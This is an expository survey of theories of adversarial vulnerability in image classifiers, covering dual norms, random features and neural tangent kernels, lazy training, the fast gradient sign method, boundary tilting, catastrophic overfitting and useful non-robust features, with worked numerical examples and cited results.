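# Linear models, neural tangent kernels and fixed feature maps as explanations of adversarial vulnerability

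## Fixed feature maps and how vulnerability is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make an otherwise accurate classifier get it wrong. For example, an image classifier that recognises a photograph of a car may call it a plane after an attacker shifts every pixel by an amount too small to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported the effect in deep neural networks. Proposed explanations since then include the large number of input dimensions, spurious correlations in the training data, and the network's sensitivity at its random starting weights.

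Deep networks are hard to analyse because training changes both the features computed from an input and the weights that combine those features into an output. Some theorists therefore study models whose features stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights. Linear regression is the oldest example, and kernel methods and random features models are others. Very wide neural networks also behave this way under certain scaling conditions, so the theory is relevant to deep learning. All of these models can have adversarial examples. Because fitting them is a linear algebra problem, a theorist can often calculate how much a small perturbation changes the output and trace the change to the data, the noise or the features. It is harder to tell whether the same causes operate in networks whose features change during training, and the question is easy to get wrong without a few definitions.

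### Budgets and dual norms

Take a classifier with a single real output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class, and an input x with label y = ±1. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, define an adversarial example as an input x + δ that is close to x and that the model misclassifies, even though it classifies x correctly.

Defining "close" requires a norm and a maximum value for it. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation δ is its ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Both belong to the ℓp family, (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p). The budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, so ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

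A perturbation δ changes a linear score w·x by w·δ. If the budget is ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the largest possible change is exactly ε‖w‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp (1/p + 1/q = 1). With an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can contribute at most ε|w_i|, and setting δ_i = ε·sign(w_i) achieves this maximum in every coordinate, for a total of ε‖w‖₁. (The fast gradient sign attack applies this rule to the gradient of a network's loss.) With an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along w and changes the score by ε‖w‖₂. For w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the attacker can move the score by 0.7 under an ℓ∞ budget and by 0.5 under an ℓ2 budget. A correctly classified input is safe exactly when its margin, y(w·x), exceeds the largest change the budget allows.

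### Four feature maps

Every model in this theory has the form f(x) = θ·φ(x), where the feature map φ turns an input with d coordinates into p numbers. The map is chosen or drawn at random before the labels are seen, and training sets only θ.

Suppose there are N training inputs. Stack their feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ and let K = ΦΦᵀ, so that the entry K_ij is the inner product φ(x_i)·φ(x_j). If K is invertible, the model can fit any set of labels Y exactly. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, recall the standard result that gradient descent on the squared error then converges to the exact fit nearest to its starting point θ₀:

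θ* = θ₀ + Φᵀ K⁻¹ (Y − Φθ₀)

When training starts from zero weights, the prediction at a new input x is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹Y, where k(x) lists the inner products of φ(x) with the training features. The prediction depends on the features only through inner products, which the kernel function computes. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is J(x)ᵀθ*, where J(x) is the Jacobian of φ at x. A fixed-feature model can therefore be fragile because its features change quickly with the input, because fitting the labels requires large weights, or both.

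The simplest map is φ(x) = x, which gives linear regression. This model has one parameter for each of the d input dimensions, so it cannot in general fit more than d arbitrary labels.

A designer can instead choose the map by hand, using features such as products of coordinates or, for images, the outputs of a bank of wavelet filters. It is often easier to choose the kernel directly. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²) corresponds to infinitely many features but can be evaluated without computing them.

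A random feature map is drawn at random instead of designed. It has the form φ(x) = σ(Vx), where V is a random k × d matrix and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Bombari and colleagues draw the entries of V from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The resulting model is a two-layer network in which the first layer is frozen and only the output coefficients are learned. Its number of parameters, k, can be chosen independently of the input dimension, d. As k grows, the random kernel converges to its average over draws of V, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

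The remaining map comes from a whole neural network. Write the network as f(x, w), with w for all its weights and w₀ for their random starting values, and expand to first order in the weights:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇_w f(x, w₀)·(w − w₀)

The right-hand side is a fixed function of x plus a linear readout with adjustable weights θ = w − w₀ and features φ(x) = ∇_w f(x, w₀), one for each weight in the network. These features, called tangent features, depend on the architecture and the random initialization, but not on the labels.

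### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel of these features, now usually shortened to NTK:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x, w₀)·∇_w f(x′, w₀)

Two inputs are similar in this sense if a small step in the weights that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. A gradient step on the squared error changes the weights by −η Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇_w f(x_i), where η is the learning rate. The output at any other input x then changes by −η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i), so each training error changes the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel value Θ(x, x_i).

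If the kernel stays constant, this equation has a closed solution, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write out in full. With f₀ for the network's output at its starting weights and X for the training inputs, the prediction at training time t is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) (Y − f₀(X))

where Θ without arguments is the N × N kernel matrix on the training set. As t grows the exponential vanishes, and what remains is kernel regression on the part of the labels that f₀ missed, plus f₀ itself. Along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ, the training error shrinks as e^(−ηλt), so the model fits the directions with large eigenvalues early. Theorists often remove f₀ by starting the network at exactly zero output, for instance by pairing each hidden neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign. This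 is more than a convenience, since f₀ is a random function with an input gradient of its own.

A two-layer network shows what the kernel contains. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(b_j·x), with m hidden neurons. The derivative with respect to a_j is σ(b_j·x)/√m, and the derivative with respect to b_j is a_j σ′(b_j·x) x/√m. Hence

Θ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_j σ(b_j·x) σ(b_j·x′) + (x·x′)(1/m) Σ_j a_j² σ′(b_j·x) σ′(b_j·x′)

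The output weights contribute the sum before the plus sign, which is the random features kernel. The hidden weights contribute the rest. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and m = 1,000, the random features model has 1,000 trainable parameters and the tangent model has 785,000. The tangent kernel is richer, but *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the features still stay fixed when training with it.

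### When training is lazy

The expansion is accurate only while w stays near w₀. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use "lazy training" to mean that the network and its linearization follow nearly the same path until training stops. A wide network can fit its data even though its weights barely move, because many small, coordinated weight changes add up to a normal-sized change in the output.

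Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that does not mention width. For the squared error with targets y*, training is lazy if

κ = ‖f₀ − y*‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its weights, at the start. In words, the output must be able to travel all the way to the labels before curvature changes the slope. Now multiply the model's output by a constant α. Both derivatives grow by α, so κ falls as 1/α, provided the starting output stays bounded. Practically any smooth model, narrow ones included, becomes lazy if it starts near zero output and α is large.

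The effect of width depends on how the network's output is scaled. For a two-layer network whose m neurons are summed and multiplied by α(m), Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ, up to constants, by m^(−1/2) + 1/(m·α(m)). With the usual α(m) = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network gets wider, and at m = 10,000 they add up to about 0.02. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 at any width, so the bound no longer implies lazy training. This scaling leads instead to the mean-field limit, in which the neurons move during training.

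The theorems on deep networks use the 1/√width scaling throughout. Jacot and colleagues assume Gaussian starting weights and a smooth nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative. As all hidden widths go to infinity, the random NTK converges to a deterministic kernel and stays there over any fixed training time, provided the accumulated size of the training signal stays bounded. Lee and colleagues add a limit on the learning rate, η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix and λ_min is positive. Under these conditions, a network of width n stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearization throughout training.

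How closely a real network follows its linearization depends on the network. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on the full CIFAR-10 image dataset, and it tracked its linearization closely. Chizat and colleagues forced standard convolutional networks into the lazy regime with α = 10⁷. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet, below the 84.2% and 82.3% that they quote for random features and hand-designed wavelet features. Part of that drop is an optimisation problem, since the linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training data. A linearized network with a purpose-built architecture had reached 77.4% in other work. The two sets of results are compatible because wide enough networks can be lazy, while the networks people use for their performance mostly are not. *Statistical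 Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also notes that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit and that their kernels change during training.

### Two senses of "linear"

A tangent model is linear in its weights but generally not in its inputs, and much confusion about adversarial examples comes from conflating the two.

| Model | Linear in the inputs | Linear in the trained weights |
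|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | yes | yes |
| Kernel, random features or NTK model | no | yes |
| Deep linear network (no nonlinearity between layers) | yes | no |
| Ordinary deep network | no | no |

An example from *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) illustrates the difference. For a two-layer network with activation σ(t) = t² and output weights of 1, the tangent model is 2Σ_j (x·a_j)(x·w_j) − c, where the w_j are the random starting weights and training chooses the a_j and the constant c. Doubling every a_j doubles the sum, but doubling x quadruples it. The input gradient is zero at the origin, and the gradient at −x is the negative of the gradient at x, so a small perturbation that raises the output at one of these points lowers it at the other. A linear classifier, by contrast, has the same gradient everywhere,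 so a given perturbation moves its output in the same direction at every input.

The argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is about linearity in the inputs. The NTK theorems do not support it, because they would hold just as well for a network whose output curves sharply between neighbouring inputs.

### Measures of vulnerability

The quantity of interest in classification is the robust error, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget makes the prediction differ from the label. In regression, it is the adversarial risk, the expected squared error after the worst perturbation of each input. Both average a maximum over perturbations, and that maximum is usually intractable to compute for a nonlinear model, so most of the theory works with gradients instead.

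| Measure | Definition | Taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | share of inputs with sign f(x + δ) ≠ y for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the data distribution |
| Input-gradient norm | dual norm of ∇f(x) | one input |
| Sensitivity | ‖x‖₂ · ‖∇f(x)‖₂ | one input |
| Dirichlet energy | mean of ‖∇f(x)‖₂² | the data distribution |
| Lipschitz constant | largest ratio of output change to input change | all pairs of inputs |

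The gradient norm extends the dual-norm formula for linear scores to any differentiable model. Dohmatob and Bietti prove that as ε goes to zero, the largest output change at x, divided by ε, tends to the dual norm of ∇f(x). Their own measure comes from squaring and averaging. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the mean squared worst-case change is ε² times the Dirichlet energy, plus smaller terms. If the model already predicts almost perfectly on clean inputs, this mean squared change also approximates its adversarial risk well.

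Bombari and colleagues let the attacker change the input by at most a fraction r of its length. To first order, this moves the output by at most r·‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖, where ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖ is the sensitivity. They count a model as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the dimension grows, and as vulnerable if its sensitivity grows too. A random perturbation typically moves the output about √d times less than a perturbation of the same length in the attacker's chosen direction, where d is the input dimension. At d = 784 that is a factor of 28, so a model can look stable under random noise and still fail under attack.

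For the ℓ2 norm, the mean gradient norm is at most the square root of the Dirichlet energy, which is at most the Lipschitz constant. All three are equal for a linear function, but they can differ widely for nonlinear functions. An example is f(x) = ½xᵀBx on Gaussian inputs in d = 784 dimensions, where B has rank one and norm 1. The square root of the Dirichlet energy is 1, while the Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius √d, where typical inputs lie, is 28.

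Only the Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. If it equals L and the margin y·f(x) exceeds εL, no perturbation of size at most ε can flip the label, so the robust error is at most the share of inputs whose margin is at most εL. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* pointed out that a large Lipschitz bound does not show that adversarial examples exist. For deep networks, the standard bound is the product of the layers' constants and grows exponentially with depth. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore uses a local version, which needs the constant only on a ball around x and guarantees that the label stays the same within some radius of that input.

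A large gradient at x does not prove that a small perturbation flips the label. One reason is that the gradient depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying f by 1,000 increases every gradient measure without changing any prediction. A more relevant number is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the distance at which the output would reach zero if f were linear near x. Bombari and colleagues deal with scale by assuming outputs of order 1. Curvature is harder to deal with. The one-dimensional function f(x) = 1 + 0.1·sin(100x) has slope 10 at zero, which suggests a flip at distance 0.1, yet it never falls below 0.9. Small gradients can mislead as well. For f(x) = tanh(50x) at x = 0.1, the linear estimate puts the boundary about 110 units away, but it is 0.1 away. A proof that the gradient is large is therefore evidence of vulnerability, often good evidence, but a conclusion about robust error also requires a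 margin and some control of curvature.

### Two data scalings

Some papers rescale inputs so that ‖x‖ = 1, and others so that ‖x‖ = √d. The second choice is natural for images, because when pixel values lie in a fixed range, the length of the input grows as √d. Changing the length from 1 to √d multiplies every perturbation by √d and divides every input gradient by √d. Sensitivity stays the same, which is why Bombari and colleagues chose it as their measure.

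Perturbation budgets from different papers need converting to the same input scaling before they can be compared. At d = 784, a perturbation of length 1/√d is 3.6% of the input's norm if ‖x‖ = 1, but only 0.13% if ‖x‖ = √d = 28. At that larger scaling, a 3.6% perturbation has length 1. Lipschitz constants also depend on the scaling. A constant of order 1 indicates robustness for unit-length inputs, and the equivalent for inputs of length √d is of order 1/√d.

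The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is vulnerable. Take Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions, whose length is close to 28, and the score f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1. Its Dirichlet energy is 1, which looks harmless, but its sensitivity is about 28 and grows with dimension. Suppose also that the true label is the sign of w·x, so the classifier is perfect. A perturbation of length 1, about 3.6% of the input's length, can flip the prediction for the 68% of inputs whose score lies between −1 and 1. The robust error is therefore 68%, because its definition holds the label fixed. But the true label flips along with the prediction, so the classifier is still correct on the perturbed inputs. Dohmatob and Bietti avoid this problem by dividing a model's Dirichlet energy by that of the function it is meant to learn. For the perfect classifier above, the ratio is 1. A ratio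 below 1 doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that outputs zero everywhere has a ratio of 0.

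## Why many small changes add up in a linear classifier

An ℓ∞ attack can move a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large even when every weight is tiny. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this fact to explain adversarial examples in general, and argues that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions of their inputs. Researchers had previously guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

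### The linearity argument

Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier therefore should not treat two images differently if no pixel differs by more than that. An ℓ∞ budget formalizes this idea by limiting how much any single pixel can change.

If each of n inputs can change by at most ε, a linear score can shift by at most ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. If m and ε stay the same, this maximum shift grows in proportion to n.

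Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072. Suppose every weight is ±1/√d, which gives w a length of 1, and let ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Each input value then contributes ε/√d ≈ 0.0006 to the shift, but with the right signs the 3,072 contributions add up to ε√d ≈ 1.74. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε, or about 0.03, so the perturbation with the right signs is about 55 times as strong as a typical random one of the same size.

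This gap helps explain why training on noisy images gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with random ±ε noise on each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked test digits. Training on adversarial examples cut the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The last premise extends the argument to deep networks. Engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. A ReLU, for example, passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped curve, usually operate near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. If a network is nearly linear for every perturbation within the budget, it has the same weakness as a linear classifier, with the network's input gradient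 in place of w.

### The fast gradient sign attack

The same premise gives a cheap attack. Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss at an input x with its correct label. To first order,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)

Maximising δ·∇ℓ(x) within the ℓ∞ budget is the linear problem again, with ∇ℓ(x) in place of w, so the solution is

δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ(x))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs a single gradient computation, whereas the attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had to solve an optimisation problem for each image. For logistic regression FGSM is exact, since the loss depends on x only through a linear score. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under attack at ε = 0.25.

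Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked models with more classes:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

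Perturbations with a budget of 0.25 are easy to see, but people can still read the MNIST digits because they are almost pure black and white. The radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near learned centres, makes many mistakes under attack but has almost no confidence in them. This fits the claim that linearity causes confident errors, but the support is modest because the network also generalises poorly.

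Linearity could also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, they should share its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a maxout network with two other models on adversarially altered digits. When softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

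### Whether dimension is to blame

The sum ε‖w‖₁ matters only relative to the margin y(w·x). Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the margin can grow with dimension as fast as the sum does.

Suppose someone enlarges the CIFAR-10 images by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, so that d = 12,288. The weight vector w still has length 1, and every weight is now ±1/√12,288. The worst perturbation moves the score by 3.48, twice as much as before. But every image's score has also doubled, because each pixel now counts four times at half the weight, so the attacker needs the same ε as before. A random perturbation still moves the score by about 0.03, so it is now weaker relative to the margin. High dimension therefore explains why a chosen perturbation moves the score much more than a random one does, but not why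 it moves the score by more than the margin. That also requires a margin that is small compared with ‖w‖₁, as can happen when a classifier relies on many features that each predict the label only weakly.

Tanay and Griffin tested the point on 3s and 7s from MNIST, which they enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, with a little noise added. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, had 2.7% error at both sizes. The ℓ2 perturbation that made the SVM misclassify 99% of test digits had length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, although the large images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

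They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an ℓ∞ attacker must turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. The change takes ε = 0.5, about 16 times the usual 8/255.

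The evidence on dimension looks different for trained networks. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) enlarged MNIST by copying each pixel into a b × b block and found that an ordinarily trained classifier was far more vulnerable on the enlarged images. It also proved that this extra fragility is avoidable. A classifier can, for example, average each block and pass the result to a robust classifier for the small images. Averaging shrinks the length of any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so the combined classifier withstands perturbations b times as long. The fragility must therefore come from how the classifier was trained.

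Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, each at a single resolution. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of images fell as resolution rose. This measure averages over pixels, so the fall isn't just an effect of larger images having longer perturbations. The researchers leave open whether it comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the architectures. Dimension therefore seems to matter for real networks, but the algebra of a dot product is not enough to explain why.

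### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on where the boundary lies. Images occupy only a small part of the input space, and they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the two classes well and still tilt so far that it passes very close to the data.

The angle of a linear classifier's boundary affects how far the boundary lies from the class means. Let b be the direction between the two class means and D the distance between them. A nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean, has its weight vector along b. If a classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint of the means and its weight vector makes an angle β with b, each mean lies at a distance (D/2)·cos β from the boundary. This distance is D/2 for the nearest-centroid classifier, where β = 0, and shrinks to zero as β approaches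 90°.

A classifier's boundary can tilt without reducing accuracy. If the data do not vary along some direction z, the classifier can put any weight on z without changing its predictions on the data. Tanay and Griffin also worked out a Gaussian case in which the variance is 1 along one direction and 10⁻⁶ along z. Tilting the boundary towards z from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of points. If the high-variance direction joins the class means, the same tilt brings the boundary 6.3 times closer to them.

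Fitting noisy or atypical examples can tilt the boundary, since small differences along z may happen to separate them. Using those differences requires large weights. Changing the score by 1 along a direction with standard deviation s takes a weight of about 1/s, which adds about 1/s² to an ℓ2 penalty, so a strong enough penalty prevents the tilt. On 3s and 7s, the tilt angle was about 4° with the strongest regularization Tanay and Griffin tried and about 83° with weak regularization. At 83°, the means are roughly eight times closer to the boundary than they are with the nearest-centroid classifier. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so some tilt was useful. With less regularization, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the perturbations came to look like faint high-frequency noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

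Regularization worked only when Tanay and Griffin applied it to raw pixels. They also tried rescaling each pixel to a standard spread, and whitening, which rescales the principal directions of the data to equal variance. They tuned the penalty for accuracy in both cases. Test error was only 1.2% and 1.5%, but the angle was about 86° after pixel rescaling and 90° after whitening. When a direction with standard deviation s is rescaled to unit variance, a weight of 1 on the rescaled input corresponds to a weight of 1/s on the original, so large original weights on low-variance directions incur little penalty. Whitening is itself a fixed feature map, φ(x) = Ax, and a classifier with weights θ on these features has input gradient Aᵀθ. This gradient can be very large even when θ is small, so penalizing the weights of a fixed-feature model does not guarantee a small input gradient.

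Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of tilting caused by overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. Both are still hypotheses about deep networks, whereas the geometry of the linear case is proved.

### Local linearity in trained networks

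The success of FGSM is the main evidence that trained networks are locally linear. But a successful one-step attack only shows that the gradient at x points towards a boundary that the step can reach. The attack would work even better if the loss curved upwards along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's class scores as they moved an input along the attack direction, and the scores followed long, nearly straight segments.

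A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That is too strong, because a line can cross many regions while the function's slope along it hardly changes. A more serious difficulty for the linear explanation is that projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient each time, beats FGSM. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites this as a sign that local nonlinearity matters.

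In experiments, making a network robust also makes it more locally linear, the opposite of what we would expect if linearity caused vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines γ as the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation over all allowed perturbations δ. The loss can then change by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, so it is stable if both the gradient and γ are small. Training on stronger attacks lowered γ. On 10,000 ImageNet images, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found linearity errors about a hundred times smaller in robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. Part of this difference may only reflect flatter functions, because scaling a function down also reduces its curvature. Even so, a locally linear network can be robust if its slope is small. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still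 treats a larger accuracy drop under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network, but that drop also depends on the size of the gradient and the margin.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can use FGSM instead of the slower multi-step attack, and this works at first. The network can then lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while still resisting FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

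Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced it to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the budget. They therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction, and unlike γ, this measure does not depend on how steep the loss is. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they recorded the following around epoch 23:

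| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so the linear approximation was very good, but afterwards it was useless. Training on FGSM examples rewards a network for classifying inputs correctly after a single gradient step. The network can achieve that either by becoming robust or by making its loss so nonlinear that the step no longer produces an input that fools it.

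Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where they could see what had changed. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Small changes to the image switched on many of its ReLUs, which changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They also added a penalty on poor gradient alignment to ordinary FGSM training, which prevented the collapse even at large perturbation budgets. Since changing the linearity changed the outcome, the link between linearity and the collapse is more than a correlation. In deep networks, though, they could not attribute the collapse to particular filters.

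Later work has examined how the collapse begins. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few FGSM examples already lower the loss before the collapse, when they should raise it. *SORA* (2026) notes that a loss that rises and then falls along the gradient must curve sharply in that direction. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a ResNet-18 every few dozen batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness to PGD dropped.

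There is less agreement on why training collapses this way. Pan interpolated between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights that was still robust. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by 69–77%, so minimizing the loss did almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust solution. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead proposes that the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a pattern that determines the prediction on its own. Either way, the collapsed network is highly vulnerable and far from linear, so local linearity cannot be necessary for adversarial examples.

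### How far the linear approximation reaches

Linearity still describes very small perturbations well. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) trained networks on adversarial examples computed from a linearization of the network being trained. The resulting models matched those trained with 40-step PGD for ℓ2 budgets up to 1.2% of the input's length, and those trained with three-step PGD up to 2%, but did worse at larger budgets. Changing every pixel by 8/255 in an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 is a perturbation of about 6%. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it suggests that standard budgets can extend well past the range where a single linearization is enough.

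Even where the linear approximation holds, it does not explain why the gradient is so large compared with the margin. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small models, they could change robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and they found that adversarial training also changed the superposition. Under their proposal, the cause lies in the features a network learns, which the linear argument takes as given.

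## Useful features that small perturbations can reverse

A linear classifier is fragile when its margin is small compared with the dual norm of its weights. Overfitting can cause this, but for some data distributions even the most accurate possible classifier is fragile, and neither more data nor a better training method would help. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of such a distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that standard image datasets also contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

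### Definitions

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f from inputs to real numbers a feature, and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For labels y = ±1 and a budget ε:

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- A useful f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget.
- f is a useful non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but its average under attack, E[min y·f(x + δ)], is negative.

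For a linear feature f(x) = w·x, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation. The feature's usefulness under attack is therefore E[y(w·x)] − ε‖w‖_q, and the feature is non-robust when ε‖w‖_q is larger than E[y(w·x)]. Tsilivis and Kempe define usefulness and robustness with accuracy instead of correlation, and apply their definitions to features built from a kernel's eigenvectors.

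These definitions cover more than Ilyas and colleagues intended. Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, that a useful non-robust feature can be the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. For example, the score of a tilted classifier in Tanay and Griffin's work is a useful non-robust feature, even though the low-variance direction that makes it fragile may contain no information about the label. So a useful non-robust feature is not by itself evidence that the data cause the vulnerability.

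### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial vulnerability comes from the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the direction opposite the label, so the average predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy.

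An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by ε against the label, which shifts their average by ε. A budget of η = 0.03 lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy to chance. A budget of 2η = 0.06 moves the mean of the average to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%, although each weak feature moves by only 6% of its standard deviation. The strong feature x₁ keeps its sign for any budget below 1.

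| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness at ε = 0.06 | Accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature x₁ | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier, linear or not, can avoid this problem. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η is at most

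δ·p/(1 − p)

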